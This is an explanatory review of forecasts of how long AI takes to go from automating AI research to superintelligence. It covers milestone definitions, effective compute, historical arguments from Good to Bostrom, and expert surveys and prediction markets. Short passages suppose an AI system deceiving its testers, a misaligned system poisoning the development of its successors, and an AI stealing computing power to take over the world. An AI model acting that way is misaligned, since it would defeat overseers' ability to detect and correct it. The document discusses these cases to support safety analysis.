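# From automated AI research to superintelligence: forecasts of the time and the number of model generations between them

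## What is being forecast, and what counts as a model generation?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond any human's. Most forecasts of it rest on the idea that AI research is intellectual work, so a capable enough AI could do it and build a better AI, which could do it better still. Researchers call the accelerating form of this loop an intelligence explosion. Forecasts of the time between AI that does all of AI research and AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything range from a few months to several decades, and on some assumptions progress stalls in between.

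These forecasts are hard to compare because forecasters measure time from different milestones, and some count new AI systems while others count units of computing power or research speed.

### How AI research works, and what it means to automate it

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training. Training has two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever earned a good score. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this second stage with teaching models to write code, solve science problems and behave as helpful and honest assistants. The largest training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter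 and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

AI systems improve through more and better chips, or through better software. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, the research group Forethought uses "software" to include algorithms, training data, fine-tuning and the ordinary code that surrounds a model and lets it use tools. Improving software requires people or AIs to come up with ideas and computing power to test them. Forecasters of a fast takeoff concentrate on software because developers can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

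Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a companion to the scenario AI 2027, describe a typical month at a leading company. Most of the computing power goes into one big training run. Teams of researchers share the rest, and each team does about one small training run a week, with still smaller runs in between to find bugs. When an idea works at the smallest scale, researchers try it at a larger one, and ideas that keep working go into the big run. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide this work into selecting experiments (having ideas, ranking them, interpreting results) and implementing them (writing the code, running it, watching it run). So far AI helps more with implementation, partly because it is easier to check whether a program works than whether an idea was worth a month of computing time. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions and experiments, and at learning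 from the results.

Automating only the coding speeds up research much less than it speeds up the coding itself. Suppose an experiment takes ten days, with four spent coding, four waiting for the chips to finish and two discussing the results. If AI codes 100 times faster, the coding takes less than an hour, but the experiment still takes about six days, so research goes about 1.7 times as fast. To speed research up much more, AI has to take over the discussion as well, and then find ways to learn more from each experiment. Full automation means that AI does all of this without people.

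Companies are now somewhere in the middle. Chan and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic, where AI completed 1% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August.

### The milestones

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, has defined its milestones more precisely than most. The definitions below come from *Takeoff Forecast* and the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), with some invented figures to make them concrete.

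| Milestone | What the AI can do | A concrete picture |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | Replace all the human programmers at an AI company | The company would sooner dismiss its software engineers than give up AI coding |
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Match the company's best coder while being 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous | A company with 1,000 researchers runs 30,000 copies, and each finishes in a day what would take the best coder a month |
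| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Do the whole job of the best human AI researchers | The research staff goes home, and the AI chooses the experiments, runs them and plans the next training run |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Do AI research vastly better than the best human researchers | If the best researcher stands 3 standard deviations above the median colleague, the AI stands 9 above |
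| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Equal or beat top human experts at virtually every cognitive task | With three months to prepare and a large technology company's resources, it could take over 95% of the remote jobs in the United States |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Do virtually every cognitive task much better than the best humans | It outclasses the best tax lawyer by twice the margin by which that lawyer outclasses an ordinary one, and does the same in nearly every other remote job |

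By definition, the SIAR's lead over the best researcher must be twice that researcher's lead over the median. The best researcher is 3 above the median, so the SIAR must be 6 above the best researcher and 9 above the median.

The meaning of "SAR" in the table has changed. *Takeoff Forecast* required a SAR to be 30 times faster than the best researchers and 30 times more numerous. The AI Futures Project later dropped that condition, and a SAR now only has to match a staff in which everyone is as good as the best member. The newer definition is easier to meet, so a forecast that measures time from it starts counting earlier.

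Some milestones could also arrive together. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow that the first superhuman coder might already be a SAR, if coding turned out to be the last skill missing. The SIAR and the two general milestones are the least closely linked, since an AI could be a superb AI researcher and a mediocre lawyer. The AI Futures Project describes its translation from research ability to general ability as very rough.

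The gap between automated research and superintelligence begins with the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and ends with artificial superintelligence (ASI). A forecast that starts at the automated coder (AC) or the superhuman coder (SC) also includes a period when people still choose the experiments.

### Effective compute

A company can build a better model by spending more computation on training or by using that computation more efficiently. Effective compute combines both in one number. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research institute Epoch AI, defines it as training compute multiplied by the gain in software efficiency. Suppose a company has 3 times as many chips as last year, and its software now needs only a quarter of the computation to reach the same ability. Its effective compute has grown by a factor of 3 × 4 = 12. With last year's software, the company would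 have needed 12 times last year's chips to train an equally good model.

The phrase "equally good" is the weak point, because someone has to choose the test for whether two models are equal, and a different test can give a different efficiency gain. The AI Futures Project acknowledged this in a 2026 update to its forecasts, and added that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability seemed increasingly doubtful. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even unlimited effective compute might not produce a system that excels at tasks with no clear way to score the answers.

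### Uplift and the pace of progress

If a company gets as much software research done in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without it, its uplift is 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland called this the AI R&D progress multiplier. AI would then improve five times as fast as it used to only if new ideas stayed as easy to find as the old ones, but they tend to get harder to find.

A hypothetical example shows how uplift differs from the pace of progress. Before AI helps, a company's researchers double the efficiency of their software in a year. Each doubling makes the next one twice as hard, and the company adds no staff or chips. AI then provides a steady uplift of 2, meaning that research goes twice as fast as it would without AI at the same point. The first doubling with AI takes six months instead of a year. The second is twice as hard, so it takes a year with AI and would have taken two without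 it. The uplift is still 2, but the pace of progress has returned to one doubling a year, the same as before AI.

The AI Futures Project's timelines model for AI 2027 implicitly treated a permanent uplift of 2 as a permanent doubling of the growth rate, an error the group found and corrected.

Two other measures are often used in place of uplift, and both tend to give larger numbers. One is the amount of code. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, cautioned that this did not mean 8 times as much research, and concluded only that each researcher's effective output had more than doubled, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. The other measure is how fast staff work. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimates in *If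 Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which is about an Anthropic model, that staff working 4 times faster would make AI progress only about 1.75 times faster, because they would not have more chips to work with.

The pace of progress needs its own measure, and effective compute is a common choice. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defined a threefold acceleration as effective compute growing three times as fast, so that a year's worth of growth at the earlier rate takes four months.

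### Three ways to count the steps

The most literal unit is the generation, a distinct, newly trained system that replaces its predecessor at the frontier. It can still be unclear where one generation ends, because a company can keep improving one pretrained model with further rounds of reinforcement learning. Chan and colleagues mention this as a possible way around long training runs, and a count of pretraining runs alone would miss those gains. Ord finds that feedback loops run at very different speeds, taking decades for a new way of making chips, months for better pretraining and seconds for the code around a model. He notes that some of these loops contain no clear generations, and suggests that governments might require leading companies to report how long their feedback loops take.

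Many forecasts don't mention specific systems. For these, one can count each fixed gain in effective compute as a generation. The usual reference is the roughly hundredfold gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4, OpenAI's language models.

Mathematical models of takeoff often count doublings instead, including doublings of research speed, where an uplift of 2 becomes 4, then 8. Doublings are convenient because they can be counted even when progress is perfectly smooth, but for the same reason they don't show how many systems there were. Ord compares two feedback loops, one that doubles its input every second and one that quadruples it every two seconds. Both have the same doubling time, but the first completes twice as many cycles in a given period.

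Suppose a company trains three new frontier systems in one year, finishing them in April, August and December. They raise effective compute by factors of 5, 5 and 4, for a total factor of 100, while uplift rises from 2 to 32. That year contains three generations, one generation-sized jump in effective compute and four doublings of research speed. If a rival reached the same December system from the same starting point in a single training run, its year would contain one generation but the same jump and doublings. So "one generation" in one forecast and "four doublings" in another may describe the same year.

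### Why the number of generations matters

An AI system is aligned if it has the goals its developers intended. Developers cannot yet confidently read a system's goals off the trained network, so much of what they know comes from watching systems misbehave and working out why. A system too weak to do great harm or evade correction is fairly safe to learn from. Each generation before systems become that capable may be a chance to see a failure and fix it. Ord worries that larger jumps between releases remove these chances, because society never encounters the systems of intermediate power.

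When AI research is automated, the system that developers are examining may also be helping to build the next one. Chan and colleagues warn that people who do less of the research could lose the opportunity and expertise to find problems, and that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors. A flaw that developers miss in one generation might then be harder to find in the next.

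Developers therefore need alignment iterations as well as new systems to study. An alignment iteration is one full cycle of training a system, testing whether it has the intended goals, finding what went wrong, and correcting it in that system or the next. A company can complete fewer iterations than generations, or more. Suppose that the company with three systems in a year has an April system that deceives its testers, and that it takes six months to find out why. When it finds the cause in October, the August system is already in use with the same flaw and the December system is already in training. The company will have had three generations that year and may not have completed one iteration. If it had found the cause in two weeks and retrained the April system in another two, it could have completed several iterations before August.

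## What did early writers expect between human-level AI and superintelligence?

Decades before anyone trained a large language model, writers predicted a short gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. Most explained why one machine would help to build a better one, but few tried to work out how long that would take.

### The first estimates

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent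 machine in the twentieth century. He did not estimate how long the explosion would last. His definition is close to what forecasters now call superintelligence (ASI), so his explosion starts roughly at the end of the period this section covers, although the same reasoning applies to a machine that beats people only at designing machines.

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Ray Solomonoff (1985), a pioneer of the theory of machine learning, listed milestones from A to G, the last three of which cover the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. At E, a machine solves problems about as well as a person in fields such as mathematics and science. At F, machines have about the capacity of the whole computer science community, and at G they have many times that. He expected the step from E to F to take not much more than ten years. By then people would be able to afford 10,000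 copies of the first machine, because computing costs were halving every four years and the early copies would help to build the later ones.

For the rest he wrote two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the research community, human and artificial, and c = 1 is the human community alone. The computing power a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1. R is yearly spending, and R = 1 is enough to buy machines equal to the human community at the starting price. In the first equation, the community grows as fast as money can buy machines. In the second, a community twice as large brings prices down twice as fast, and A is set at 0.17 so that people alone would halve the price every four years. Together they give dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Because of the squared term, c reaches infinity in a finite time, which is 4.6 years for R = 1, about 11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.5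 years for R = 0.01.

Solomonoff settled on R = 0.1. He guessed that hardware to match one brain cost $10 million in 1985, so hardware to match 10,000 brains would cost $100 billion. He expected that cost to fall to $100 million in forty years, when spending $10 million a year would buy a tenth of the hardware annually, giving R = 0.1. He took the infinity in his equations as a sign that they break down, but he thought hundredfold growth, which he called milestone G, was very likely within those 11 years.

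The growth is very uneven. For R = 0.1, the community takes a little over five years to double, another four and a half to reach ten times its original size, and about one more to reach a hundred times. The equation starts with human researchers alone, so the machines spend the first five years catching up with people. It gives less than six years from F, where the two are equal, to G.

Solomonoff had evidence for one of his inputs, the falling price of computing, but none for his assumption that twice as many researchers make prices fall twice as fast. He also warned that past gains in computing had come from radically new technologies, and that expecting more of these beyond the ones already in sight was a matter of faith.

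The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge expected a much faster transition. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a range he based on hardware trends. He then asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" later, and said he could offer only analogies, chiefly the rise of humankind. People solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can try things out in their heads, and machines could do the same much faster. This analogy is a reason to expect fast change, but not to expect it within a month rather than a decade.

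Vinge also saw that speeding up a mind does not necessarily make it better. A dog's mind running at very high speed might never reach a human insight, even after a thousand years of dog experience. Solomonoff's hundredfold community, which he counted in copies of a human-level machine, might have the same limitation.

### Doublings that keep getting shorter

The best-known calculation comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in a 1996 essay that Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes. Computing speed had been doubling about every two years. Yudkowsky supposed that a doubling takes two years of work, and that AIs equal to human researchers take the work over. They need two years for the first doubling. They then think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one calendar year, the next six months, and so on:

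2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Each doubling takes half of the time that remains, so the total approaches four years but never exceeds it. The tenth doubling takes about a day and a half. After it, the AIs are 1,024 times as fast as they were at the start, and all the later doublings together take another day and a half.

The total is four years only if every doubling takes half as long as the one before. This happens only if each doubling needs the same amount of work as the last and all of the work speeds up along with the AIs. The table lets the amount of work per doubling vary.

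| Work per doubling, compared with the previous one | Length of the first four doublings, in years | Time until speed becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | 8 years |
| Twice as much | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Never |
| Three times as much | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | Never, and progress slows down |

If the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes a fixed fraction r of the time of the one before, the total is 2/(1 − r) years when r is below 1 and infinite otherwise. Researchers now use models of self-accelerating research to study a similar question about how fast ideas get harder to find. The total is also infinite if each doubling includes a fixed delay that can't be shortened. For example, if every doubling requires three months in a chip factory, speed can double at most four times a year.

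Other members of the Extropians mailing list, where Yudkowsky presented the argument, objected at once. Hanson (1996), an economist, replied that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had not shown that computer power doubles every two *subjective* years (years as the faster researchers experience them). The next day Leitl (1996) denied that it was doubling even every two calendar years, because he thought computers had already reached saturation.

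Leitl was too pessimistic. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports that the number of transistors on a given area of chip was still growing on schedule, although the speed of single processors had fallen behind in 2004. Hanson's second objection has held up better. The same paper notes that Intel needed exponentially more researcher-hours and money for successive generations of chips, though these inputs grew more slowly than the computing power. That pattern resembles the second row of the table more than the first. Yudkowsky had evidence for the two years at the start of his series, but not for the halving. He had used the series to predict a singularity by 2021. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete and no longer endorsed either the date or the argument from hardware trends.

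### Chalmers's argument from successive generations

David Chalmers, a philosopher, wanted to make the argument precise enough that anyone who rejected it would have to say which step was wrong. In his terms, "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He has three premises, each of which assumes that no obstacle of the kind he calls a defeater gets in the way:

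1. AI will arrive before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

The argument concludes that, unless something prevents it, there will be AI++ before too long. AI++ is AI that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse, which is a higher bar than ASI. The step from AI+ (AI more intelligent than any human) to AI++ is the closest match to the gap between automated AI research and superintelligence.

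Chalmers stipulated, rather than estimated, that "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. He thought "within years" would also be reasonable for "soon after", and noted that some people would say "within days" for the last step, but he chose decades because that was conservative and still interesting. Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to matter, since ordinary trends such as rising IQ scores would eventually lead to the same result. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that IQ scores rising at three points a decade would add only 90 points in 300 years.

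The second premise depends on whether people reach human-level AI by a method they can easily improve, which Chalmers calls an extendible method. Biological reproduction makes human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at reproducing doesn't make the children more intelligent. Simulating a brain in a computer isn't extendible either, because past a certain point a more exact copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training.

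The third premise involves successive generations of AI systems. Chalmers assumes that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis. If the first AI+ is δ times as intelligent as its creator, it can then create a system δ times as intelligent as itself, which can do the same. If superintelligence requires a hundredfold increase, reaching it takes log_δ 100 generations, or log 100 / log δ.

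That formula gives a number of generations but no number of years. The table adds two assumptions about how long a generation takes.

| Gain per generation | Generations needed for a hundredfold gain | If every generation takes 2 years | If the first takes 2 years and each later one half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49 | 98 years | Just under 4 years |
| 50% | 12 | 24 years | Just under 4 years |
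| 100% | 7 | 14 years | Just under 4 years |
| 900% | 2 | 4 years | 3 years |

The gain per generation determines whether the process lasts four years or a century if generations have a fixed length, but it hardly affects the total time if each generation takes half as long as the one before. In the halving case, it still determines how many generations occur near the end. With a 10% gain per generation, the last 42 of the 49 generations would fall within 12 days. Chalmers expected short generations because he thought AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the brain.

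Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. A 10% gain in intelligence might make possible only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, in which case no system would ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than the creator of the first AI+. When the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that shrinking gains reach a limit, Chalmers replied that his definitions rule out shrinking gains, and that the open question is whether the proportionality thesis is true. He was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on that thesis. His own support for it is thin: he points out that a modest difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. But this compares two people who faced the same problem, and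 in a chain of designers each may face a harder problem than the last.

Chalmers also showed that the argument works if one ability, such as programming, improves itself and other abilities rise with it, even if there is no single thing called intelligence. If programming ability doubles with each generation but has to improve a thousandfold before the other abilities improve a hundredfold, that hundredfold improvement takes 10 generations instead of 7. There could therefore be several generations of superintelligent AI researchers (SIARs) before the first ASI.

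A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motives: people or AIs might not want to build a successor, or might stop others from building one. Chalmers thought motives were the more likely obstacle. But when he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not try to prevent such AI, because a foreign power might then build it first.

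Chalmers also suggested creating a defeater on purpose. Developers could give the first AI+ systems a strong aversion to creating successors, study them carefully, and only then decide whether to build the next generation. He called this a "cautious intelligence explosion" and considered it very far from foolproof. The length of the gap would then depend largely on how long developers chose to study each generation.

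### One machine or a whole economy

By 2013 Yudkowsky had replaced his series with the more general question of how large an AI's next gains would be if it put its gains in ability back into improving AI. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because a few of the neutrons came from slow decay. If all of them had appeared at once, the same multiplication factor would have doubled the level every tenth of a second. Cycle length matters as much for AI, as the table of generations shows.

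Yudkowsky set out three cases. If returns are poor, each improvement leads to a smaller one and progress slows to a stop. If they are about as good as in the world economy so far, growth continues and gradually speeds up. If they are much better, the first AI to sustain them improves itself very quickly, by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing computing power.

He attributed the middle case to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed the description. On this view, no single researcher or machine contributes more than a tiny part of the progress in computer science, and a human-level AI would be one more contributor in a world of seven billion people. AIs would raise growth gradually as they became cheaper and took over more of the work. Past accelerations in world growth, such as the one that came with industry, give some support to Hanson's 1998 prediction that the world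 economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year. That prediction concerns the rate of growth and does not give a date for superintelligence. Hanson's blog post *When Is "Soon"?* contrasts this kind of change with the scenarios that Yudkowsky preferred, such as a harmless-looking machine in a basement that becomes powerful enough over a weekend to take over the world.

Hanson's objection is strong against a lone machine in a basement but weaker against a company running tens of thousands of copies of an AI researcher, because that company could supply a large share of the world's AI research by itself. It would still need chips, machinery and electricity from the rest of the economy.

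The historical evidence on returns is mixed. Yudkowsky argued from human evolution that greater intelligence did not need exponentially more effort, since the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Computer chess seems to count against this argument. Chess ratings rose in a straight line for more than 30 years while both hardware and algorithms improved exponentially, according to a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

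How discouraging this is depends on the scale. An advantage of 100 rating points means an expected win rate of 64%, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8. Linear growth in ratings is therefore exponential growth in odds. Chalmers had warned that an argument that succeeds on one measure of intelligence can fail on a logarithmic version of it. Yudkowsky concluded that no single law covers all the historical cases, and proposed models of the underlying causes instead. He gave no length for the explosion beyond "relatively quickly".

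### Slow, moderate and fast takeoffs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), gave names to the possible speeds. As AI Impacts, a research group, summarises them, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom explained the speed with a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

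Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, whether from people or the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose the AI does all the work, and its effort grows in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence does, the extra effort cancels the extra difficulty, and intelligence rises by the same amount every year. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential. To make a forecast from the ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance, a forecaster would have to measure both. For numbers, Bostrom turned to a survey of experts that he ran with Vincent Müller.

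Bostrom's classes also don't specify how to tell when a takeoff has begun or ended. In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on economic statistics. Under this test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought very powerful AI would transform the economy before incredibly powerful AI arrived.

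A takeoff that is slow by this test can still be very fast. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a case in which AI can replace human workers perfectly and its output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as all humans to producing three times as much, which raises the total from two to four times human output. Four years before that year began, AI produced about 1% as much as humans. Over those four years, AI's growth and some ordinary growth in human output had already doubled the economy, so the takeoff counts as slow.

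Christiano's test does not measure the gap between automated AI research and superintelligence either. Suppose world output doubles over four years as AI spreads through the economy. At the end of the fourth year, AI takes over all AI research, and six months later it is superintelligent. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's test and moderate by Bostrom's classes, and the gap is six months.

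## What do surveys and prediction markets say about the gap?

Surveys and forecasting websites collect many people's guesses about the gap instead of deriving it from a model of AI research. The large surveys measure the gap from human-level AI, which may arrive well after AI automates AI research. Their respondents have typically given about a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI, and a 50% to 75% chance within thirty years.

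### Within two years or within thirty

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the oldest of these surveys, a questionnaire sent to four groups in 2012 and 2013. The questionnaire defined human-level AI as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents had to suppose that such AI exists, then give the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years of that point.

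| Group | Replies | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

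The overall figure is as high as 75% in large part because participants at the AGI conferences were both the largest group and the most confident. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, and those 29 put the chance for thirty years at only 50%. Some sceptics also declined to take part, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents to reply, but only three did, too few to show whether the others held different views.

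AI Impacts later put similar questions to a much larger group, researchers who had recently published at leading machine-learning venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of 1,634 researchers replied in 2016. The 2022 round had 738 respondents. The 2023 round had 2,778, from five conferences and a journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares all three rounds.

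These surveys set a higher bar for human-level AI: unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent then answered one of three questions, so each question had between 200 and 400 answers per round. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the wording:

- How likely is AI that is "vastly better than humans at all professions" within 2 and within 30 years of human-level AI?
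- How likely is it that technological progress will become dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten, within the same periods?
- How likely is the intelligence explosion argument to be broadly correct? In this version, AI does nearly all research and development, and the feedback makes technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years.

| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
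|---|---|---|---|
| Vastly better AI within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Vastly better AI within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Dramatically faster progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Dramatically faster progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Explosion argument broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |

The median answers barely changed in seven years, even though the forecast date for human-level AI moved from 2061 to 2047. Respondents disagreed a lot, however. In 2016 a quarter of them put the chance of vastly better AI within two years at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. In 2023, 29% thought the explosion argument was likely to be correct and 47% thought it was unlikely. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, ran another round in 2024 but had not published its results by October 2025.

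These answers don't give a median gap, because respondents gave probabilities for only two points in time. Suppose one researcher sees a 70% chance of a gap of three to five years, and another sees a 70% chance of a gap of 20 to 25 years. If both put 10% on less than two years and 20% on more than 30, their survey answers would be identical.

The survey's milestones also differ from automated AI research and superintelligence (ASI). The first requires AI to do "every task", which includes physical work. If AI takes over AI research in 2030, robots can do plumbing by 2036 and superintelligence follows in 2037, the gap is one year by the survey's definition but seven years from automated research. For the second milestone, AI Impacts told respondents that "vastly better" could mean vastly cheaper. A machine that did every job slightly better than people at a thousandth of the cost would count,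 although it would not be superintelligent.

### Forecasts in months

Metaculus, a website where people compete to make accurate forecasts but do not bet money, has asked directly about the length of the gap. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) covers the time from "weak" AGI, a lower bar than full AGI, to the first superintelligent AI. In late 2025 the median forecast was 33 months, from 332 forecasters. Collectively, they put a quarter of their probability on less than 9 months and a quarter on more than 11 years. At an earlier reading, forecasters put 12% on more than fifty years.

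The median had been 42 months with 283 participants and 30 months with 320, which are small changes compared with such a wide spread. A similar question, Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), measures the time until a superintelligent "oracle", a system that answers questions. Its median was 19 months at one reading and 22 months at a later one.

Metaculus forecasters expect a considerably shorter gap than the surveyed researchers do. They give at least a 25% chance that superintelligence follows within two years, while the researchers give 10%, even though the Metaculus question starts from an easier milestone and so leaves further to go. Differences between the two groups may explain this, since anyone interested can forecast on Metaculus, whereas AI Impacts wrote to every author it could reach. Metaculus forecasters also have little chance to learn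 from their mistakes on this question, which is scheduled to resolve in 2200.

### What recent panels have asked

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions). In the April and May 2026 round, the institute defined AGI as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. This is somewhat easier to achieve than top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI).

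*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These forecasts are only about when human-level AI will arrive, so an expert who expects it in 2050 could expect superintelligence in 2051 or 2090. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across the panel's earlier questions, the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

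A small pilot study by METR and the same institute came closer to addressing the gap. In 2025 they asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress, measured by the growth of effective compute, would become three times as fast before 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. When they assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, to 20.5%.

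They also considered a case in which a panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers, which is close to the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). In that case, the surveyed experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. Even a steady threefold acceleration would leave a gap of five years if superintelligence is 15 years of progress away at the old pace. METR calls the results only suggestive, partly because the sample was small and its experts were not representative of AI experts in general.

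### How much the wording matters

The 2023 AI Impacts survey shows how sensitive such forecasts are to wording. One randomly chosen group estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and another estimated the same for every *occupation*. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The researchers fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

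Grace and colleagues could not explain the 69-year difference. The second group had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder. Only the first group was told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The form of the question also affected the forecasts. When people named the year by which human-level AI would have a given probability, their forecasts reached even odds in 17 years, compared with 34 when they gave probabilities for fixed years. Adamczewski (2024) adds in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and combining the curves requires further judgements.

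Survey wording makes it especially hard to tell when the gap begins. In 2016 one group gave machines even odds of doing every task within 45 years. A different group was asked about several occupations, and its median estimate for the job of AI researcher was 80 years among people educated in Europe, 109 in Asia and 124 in North America. Taken literally, these answers imply that machines would do every task decades before they could do AI research. Subtracting one estimate from another would therefore give a meaningless gap, and the difference between two medians is not the median difference in any case.

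The answers about superintelligence may be just as sensitive to how a survey is done. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that surpass people in "most" professions, and the thirty-year median was 75%. AI Impacts asked about "all" professions, and the thirty-year medians were 50–60%. The wording could account for much of that difference, but so could the choice of respondents.

Low response rates look like a smaller problem. Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. Grace's *FAQ* on the surveys notes that the invitation did not mention risk, that 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and that a comparable survey of AI researchers had a 4% response rate. People who had studied in Asia were less likely to reply and tended to expect human-level AI sooner, so a fuller sample might have given somewhat earlier dates.

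Even with a higher response rate, the respondents' lack of preparation would remain a problem. Only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which is a much broader subject than the speed of a takeoff. Someone who knows how current systems work can publish a machine-learning paper without having any view about how quickly ideas get harder to find or how much research depends on computing power, and the length of the gap may depend on both.

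### The forecasters' record

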